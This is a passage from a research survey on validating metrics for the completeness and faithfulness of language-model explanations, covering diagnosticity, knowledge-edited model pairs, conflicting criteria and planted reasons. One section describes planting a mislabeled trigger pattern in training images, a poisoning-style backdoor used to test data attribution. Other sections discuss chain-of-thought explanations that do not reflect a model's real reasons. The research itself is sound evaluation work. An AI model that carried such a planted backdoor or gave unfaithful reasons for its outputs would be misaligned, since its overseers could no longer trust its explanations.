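A coverage score depends on how finely the method divides up the facts. Dejl and colleagues scored five models' answers to 500 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with three web pages as background for each question. The two better methods both ranked gpt-oss-120b first and Qwen 2.5 72B last. But gpt-oss-120b's coverage was 71% when the judge asked questions and 83% when the judge listed the facts directly. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether an answer is complete.

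Errors in the background texts carry over to the list, so if a web page contains a false claim, an answer loses points for leaving it out. As with other coverage scores, an answer that copies out all the background texts gets full marks.

Missing facts aren't equally important, either. Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. They rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1 and add them to get the fact's weight. Suppose an answer includes the one fact rated 5 on both scales but omits four facts rated 2 on both. Its ordinary recall is 1/5, or 20%. The main fact has a weight of 2 and the others 0.5 each, so its weighted recall is 2/4, or 50%.

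The paper's results don't fully support its conclusion that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Incomplete evidence probably also distorts the precision figures. On biographies of the 183 people from *FActScore*, GPT-4o mini's precision was only 13.3%, whereas human annotators had given the much older ChatGPT 58.3%. The retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted most of the failed claims, so many of those claims may be true. Short documents can therefore make an answer look complete, because they yield few expected facts, and inaccurate, because they don't mention much of what it states.

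## How can an explanation metric be validated?

Researchers can check a factuality score against a record of what is true, such as timing data or an encyclopedia, but they have no such record of a language model's reasons. Instead, they often collect human ratings of explanations and trust the metric that best agrees with those ratings. This is a sensible way to validate a measure of plausibility, but it can't validate a measure of faithfulness.

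### Agreement with people, and with other metrics

If a loan model rejected an applicant because of her postcode, raters who can't see inside the model will probably prefer an explanation that cites her debts. A metric that matched their ratings would score the false explanation above the true one.

Human highlights have the same weakness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes HateXplain, a benchmark whose annotators marked the words that could justify their decisions. Researchers can use those words as "ground-truth explanations", but they only describe the annotators' decisions. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that determine the right label from those that influence the model's prediction. The two sets of features differ whenever a model has learned a shortcut.

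Agreement between metrics isn't enough to validate them either, since two metrics can share a flaw. For example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency both give excellent scores to an explanation that highlights a whole film review. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) measures how much several metrics agree as models are optimized, but does not claim that any of them is valid.

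### Diagnosticity

A better test is to give the metric pairs of explanations, one known to be more faithful than the other, and count how often it ranks them correctly. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, called this diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = P(metric scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

With ties counting as half, which is a later refinement, the estimate is

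diagnosticity ≈ (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A metric that ranks 60 pairs correctly, ties on 20 and gets 20 wrong has a diagnosticity of 0.70. Random scores would get 0.50.

To validate a metric, we need to know which explanation is more faithful before we have a metric we trust. Chan and colleagues settled for pairs in which one explanation is very likely to be more faithful, comparing highlights from established methods, such as LIME, with highlights that gave every word a random importance. They also proved that if, for example, each pair has less than a 2% chance that the supposedly more faithful explanation is actually the less faithful one, the estimate is off by less than two percentage points.

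Of the six metrics they tested, comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best. Metrics that only record whether deletions change the model's answer did worst.

This is weaker support for the two *ERASER* scores than it looks. Two of the methods that supplied the "faithful" highlights delete words and observe the model's output. The scores do the same, so they may favor those methods for that reason alone. Random highlights are also easy to outscore. None of the pairs compared a short, accurate highlight with one that covers the whole text, so a metric could get perfect diagnosticity and still reward padding.

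### The same answer for different reasons

Testing a metric for written explanations requires unfaithful explanations that are fluent, because any metric could reject random words. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edits a model's knowledge to make two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. An explanation that is faithful to one version is then unfaithful to the other, even though both explanations are fluent and support the answer.

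| Task | Question and shared answer | Reason in one version | Reason in the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? No | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? France | Paris is the capital of France | Paris is a city in France |
| Object counting | How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits? Two | Grape and kiwifruit | Countertop and kiwifruit |
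| Multi-hop reasoning | A question that takes several facts to answer | One false version of a needed fact | Another false version |

In the main experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations to match the edits, and the "edit" was a statement of the new facts at the start of the prompt. They tested six metrics, one of them in two forms. These are the diagnosticity scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

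| Metric | What it measures | Fact-checking (Qwen / Gemma) | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filler Tokens | Fall in confidence when dots replace the explanation | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early Answering | Fall in confidence when only the first third remains | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding Mistakes | Fall in confidence after errors go in | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
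| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | Whether the same input words drive the answer and the explanation | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | The same | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Paraphrasing | Whether confidence survives rewording | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

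Of the 56 scores, 41 are below 0.6 and 16 are no better than chance. Only Filler Tokens scored above chance on every task with both models.

The result for simulatability follows from the design, because a model that reads either explanation in a pair will predict "No". Simulatability could distinguish the two explanations only if that model had to predict something else, such as whether the edited model thinks Rihanna has a law degree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* scored explanations on related questions like this. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) does something similar for models that choose actions. An evaluator uses each explanation to make five predictions about what the model would do in altered situations, and the researchers check whether they are right. This score is a form of precision, so the paper also measures how informative the explanation is.

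Continuous scores were generally more diagnostic than yes-or-no ones. Suppose replacing a faithful explanation with dots lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 70%, while replacing an unfaithful one lowers it to 90%. The answer stays the same both times, so the two explanations get the same yes-or-no score. With Qwen on fact-checking, the yes-or-no version of Filler Tokens scored 0.50 and the continuous version 0.83. The continuous version did better in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and three of the four exceptions involved Paraphrasing.

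### Did the edits take hold?

All of this depends on the edited models really having the reasons that the researchers gave them. To check, Zaman and Srivastava measured which explanation in each pair was more predictable to the edited model. It was nearly always the faithful one on fact-checking, but less than half of the time on analogies, perhaps because the models had already learned the real capitals too well. Some of the "unfaithful" explanations on analogies may therefore have been the faithful ones, so CC-SHAP's scores on that task, 0.94 with Gemma and 0.32 with Qwen, are equally hard to interpret.

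The researchers also tried MEMIT, a method that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. Its edits worked much better on analogies and counting but much worse on fact-checking. Filler Tokens fell from 0.83 to 0.50 on fact-checking, and we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the metric and how much to the failed edits.

Filler Tokens' lead is fragile in other ways too. On analogies, its diagnosticity fell from 0.93 for the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen to 0.36 for the 32-billion version and 0.22 for the 72-billion version, although the edits seemed to work better in larger models. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, Filler Tokens scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on all four tasks. But those explanations often didn't reflect the edits, so the pairs no longer included a clearly faithful explanation.

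Damaged text, which also affects deletion scores, causes part of the problem. Early Answering cuts an explanation off after a third of its characters, often mid-sentence. Cutting it at a more natural point brought the two models' results closer together on three of the four tasks. Filler Tokens usually became more diagnostic when a single set of dots replaced the whole explanation, instead of three dots for every character.

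The framework can't test a metric that needs the model to write a new explanation after each change to the input. This rules out the counterfactual word test and should also rule out the correlational scores and F-AUROC. The explanations in each pair give different reasons but the same number of them, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that a metric penalizes padding. Filler Tokens probably doesn't penalize it, since replacing an explanation with dots removes the real reasons along with the padding.

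### When reasonable criteria disagree

Diagnosticity assumes that one explanation in each pair is simply more faithful, but metrics often differ on which one. Chan and colleagues give the example of the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four highlights, sufficiency ranked LIME's last, while a metric that counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the model changes its answer ranked it first.

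*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega, argues that such conflicts needn't mean that one of the metrics is broken. They break each criterion into three choices:

- **Comparison:** which altered inputs to set beside the original.
- **Assessment:** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favor.
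- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results into one number, for instance by averaging them.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency compare and assess highlights differently, so they can rank the same highlights in opposite orders. For example, a model might be 95% confident that the review "Brilliant, superb, never boring" is positive.

| Highlight | Confidence without it | Confidence on it alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
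| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Brilliant" | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "Never" | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Deleting "brilliant" from the film review barely changes the prediction, because "superb" remains, but "brilliant" alone is almost enough to produce it. "Never" alone has little effect, but without it the review describes the film as boring. Comprehensiveness therefore scores "never" higher, while sufficiency scores "brilliant" higher, and neither score is wrong. A highlight can mean that the prediction depended on these words or that these words were enough to produce it, and the highlight alone doesn't show which.

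Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not a fully specified requirement. All the criteria test whether a claim about the model is accurate, but somebody has to decide which claim to test, and that depends on what the explanation is for. For example, a developer looking for a shortcut may want to know what the answer depended on.

Shanklin and colleagues use loan refusals as their case. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons for a refusal by Shapley values, which divide the gap between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors. In an example Shanklin and colleagues constructed, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk only when they occur together.

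| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. If the record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting that one entry would help most. Ranking by the last column isn't clearly better. It would name credit history and credit use, and fixing both removes only 4 points, compared with 5.5 for the Shapley pair and 7 for delinquency plus either credit history or credit use. This ranking also doesn't handle a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad, since fixing one alone changes nothing.

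The law's purposes narrow some choices more than others. An official commentary gives the example of comparing a refused applicant with people at or just above the passing score, which supports using a barely approved applicant as the reference. But the commentary gives no method for dividing a joint effect.

The argument is limited because the framework covers only criteria that compare the model's scores on different inputs. It leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, and tests of internal computation. This restriction partly explains its finding that the criteria share one standard of accuracy. Some disagreements are also plainly technical and hard to see as disputes about what the explanation claims. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed depending on what the researchers substituted for the deleted parts of an input.

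### Planting the reasons

Researchers can also build a model's reasons into its training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a method, proposed by Bastings and colleagues, in which researchers plant a shortcut word in the training texts, confirm that the trained model uses it, and then check whether a highlighting method ranks it near the top. The confirmation is essential because a model can ignore a shortcut, in which case the shortcut isn't one of its reasons.

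*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to explanations that name the training examples behind a prediction. The researchers stamped a small pattern on 1% of a set of training images, 50 in each class, and gave them the wrong label. The model then mislabeled nearly all stamped test images, so the stamped training images must be responsible. An explanation lists 50 training images, and its score is the share of the responsible images it includes. If all 50 stamped images from a class count as responsible, padding the list can't raise the score, because the precision of a 50-image list then equals its recall.

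Planted reasons also help separate self-knowledge from good guessing, which the inserted-word tests can't do. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to the attributes of the options they chose between. After confirming that the models' choices followed the planted weights (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87), it asked the models what weights they used. Their reports matched the real weights to a meaningful degree. Reports from the models before fine-tuning were almost unrelated to those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense couldn't have produced the match.

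Hints, which the chain-of-thought tests also used, are an easier way to plant a reason. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict whether a hint would change an answer, which researchers could check by removing the hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses hints to produce chains of thought with labels known by construction.

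A single planted reason tests coverage better than precision. If an explanation names the planted word and ten others, we know it found the shortcut, but the model may also have used some of the other ten. Counting false reasons requires knowing all of the model's reasons. Fully synthetic data makes this easier, because researchers can remove a feature without damaging the text, but it is less realistic. A metric that works when one word is decisive may still fail on a model that weighs fifty words about equally.

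### Five edits that any metric should survive

Researchers already test factuality metrics by deliberately adding errors to good answers. *BUMP* (2022) pairs each correct summary of an article with one that contains an error, and counts how often a metric scores the faulty one lower. This measures diagnosticity for source support. *Can we trust the judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2025) tests factuality metrics on reference answers corrupted in controlled ways. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* stress-tests metrics to see whether they respond to errors or to surface features of the text.

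The same approach works for explanations if the real reasons are known. For the loan model that refused an applicant because of high debts and a recent missed payment, an evaluator can start with an explanation that gives exactly those two reasons, then make one edit at a time.

| Edit | Example | Coverage | Precision (faithfulness) | F1 | Share of statements true of the applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
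| None | Debts and the missed payment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Add something true but irrelevant | "You also moved house last year" | 100% | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| Add a false reason | "You also went bankrupt", when she didn't | 100% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Delete a key reason | Only the debts | 50% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | "You owe a lot and recently paid late" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
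| Swap in another case's explanation | "Your job is new and your deposit is small" | 0% | 0% | 0% | Depends on the applicant |

A sound faithfulness score should respond as F1 does here:

1. **True but irrelevant text.** The score should fall if the text presents the addition as a reason. If the addition is only background, such as a paragraph on how credit scores work, the score may stay the same but should never rise.
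2. **A false reason.** The score should fall. A score for factual correctness should fall too, whereas it should ignore the house move.
3. **A missing key reason.** The score should fall, and by more than it does for a minor reason.
4. **A paraphrase.** The score should stay the same. It helps to write one paraphrase longer than the original and one shorter, because that separates length from content.
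5. **Another case's explanation.** The score should drop to near its minimum, however well the text reads. The other case must have different reasons, or the swapped explanation could be faithful by luck.

The test involves scoring many explanations before and after each edit and reporting how often the score moves in the right direction, as with diagnosticity. Paraphrasing an explanation shows how much its score varies when the meaning stays the same, and a drop smaller than that shouldn't count. It also helps to plant some reasons that readers would find odd, such as a punctuation mark, because a judge that rewards plausibility will mark down a true explanation that names one.

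All five edits are necessary. A score that counts only coverage does not detect either addition, and a fact-checker does not detect the irrelevant addition or the missing reason. A length adjustment penalizes a longer paraphrase. A score that falls whenever the text changes would pass the test for every edit except the paraphrase.

The validation has to be adapted for some metrics. Highlights can't be paraphrased, so only four of the edits apply to them. The inserted-word tests score a whole set of explanations at once, so every explanation in the set has to be edited, for instance by appending the full input to each.

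### The alternatives and the evidence behind them

The better-designed scores described so far have very different kinds of support. In the table, "simulation" covers both how much a model's explanation helps predict its behavior and how accurate the explanation's implied predictions are.

| Alternative | What researchers validated it against | What remains untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1, IoU and correlation for neuron descriptions | Missing-labels and extra-labels tests, and neurons with known meanings | Whether the description captures the neuron's effect on the answer |
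| Soft erasure | Random highlights | Padded highlights and planted reasons |
| Normalized AOPC | Small artificial models with known reasons | Large language models with planted reasons |
| Filler Tokens | Models edited to give one answer for different reasons | Padded explanations, and why the results change with model size |
| CCT, phi-CCT and F-AUROC | Proofs about explanations whose mentions are unrelated to influence | Explanations of known faithfulness |
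| Simulation | The model's actual behavior in related cases | Whether correct predictions come from the model's real reasons or from good guesses |
| The 0-to-4 coverage scale for chains of thought | Chains with paragraphs or steps removed | Whether the model used the reasoning it wrote |
| Length adjustment | For AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena votes and prompts for short or long answers; for HealthBench, OpenAI's models at several verbosity settings | Whether the points it removes came from padding or from useful content |
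| Conjunctive scoring of rubrics | Physician-agreed criteria kept out of training, graded by a language model | Expert readers, and errors that no criterion covers |
| Joint precision and recall of facts | Racing and weather records, and human ratings in the LiveRAG contest | Faithfulness, and open-ended questions with no complete list of facts |
| Exact check of reasons for a denial | Written rules, and hand labels for 200 explanations | Decisions that don't follow written rules |
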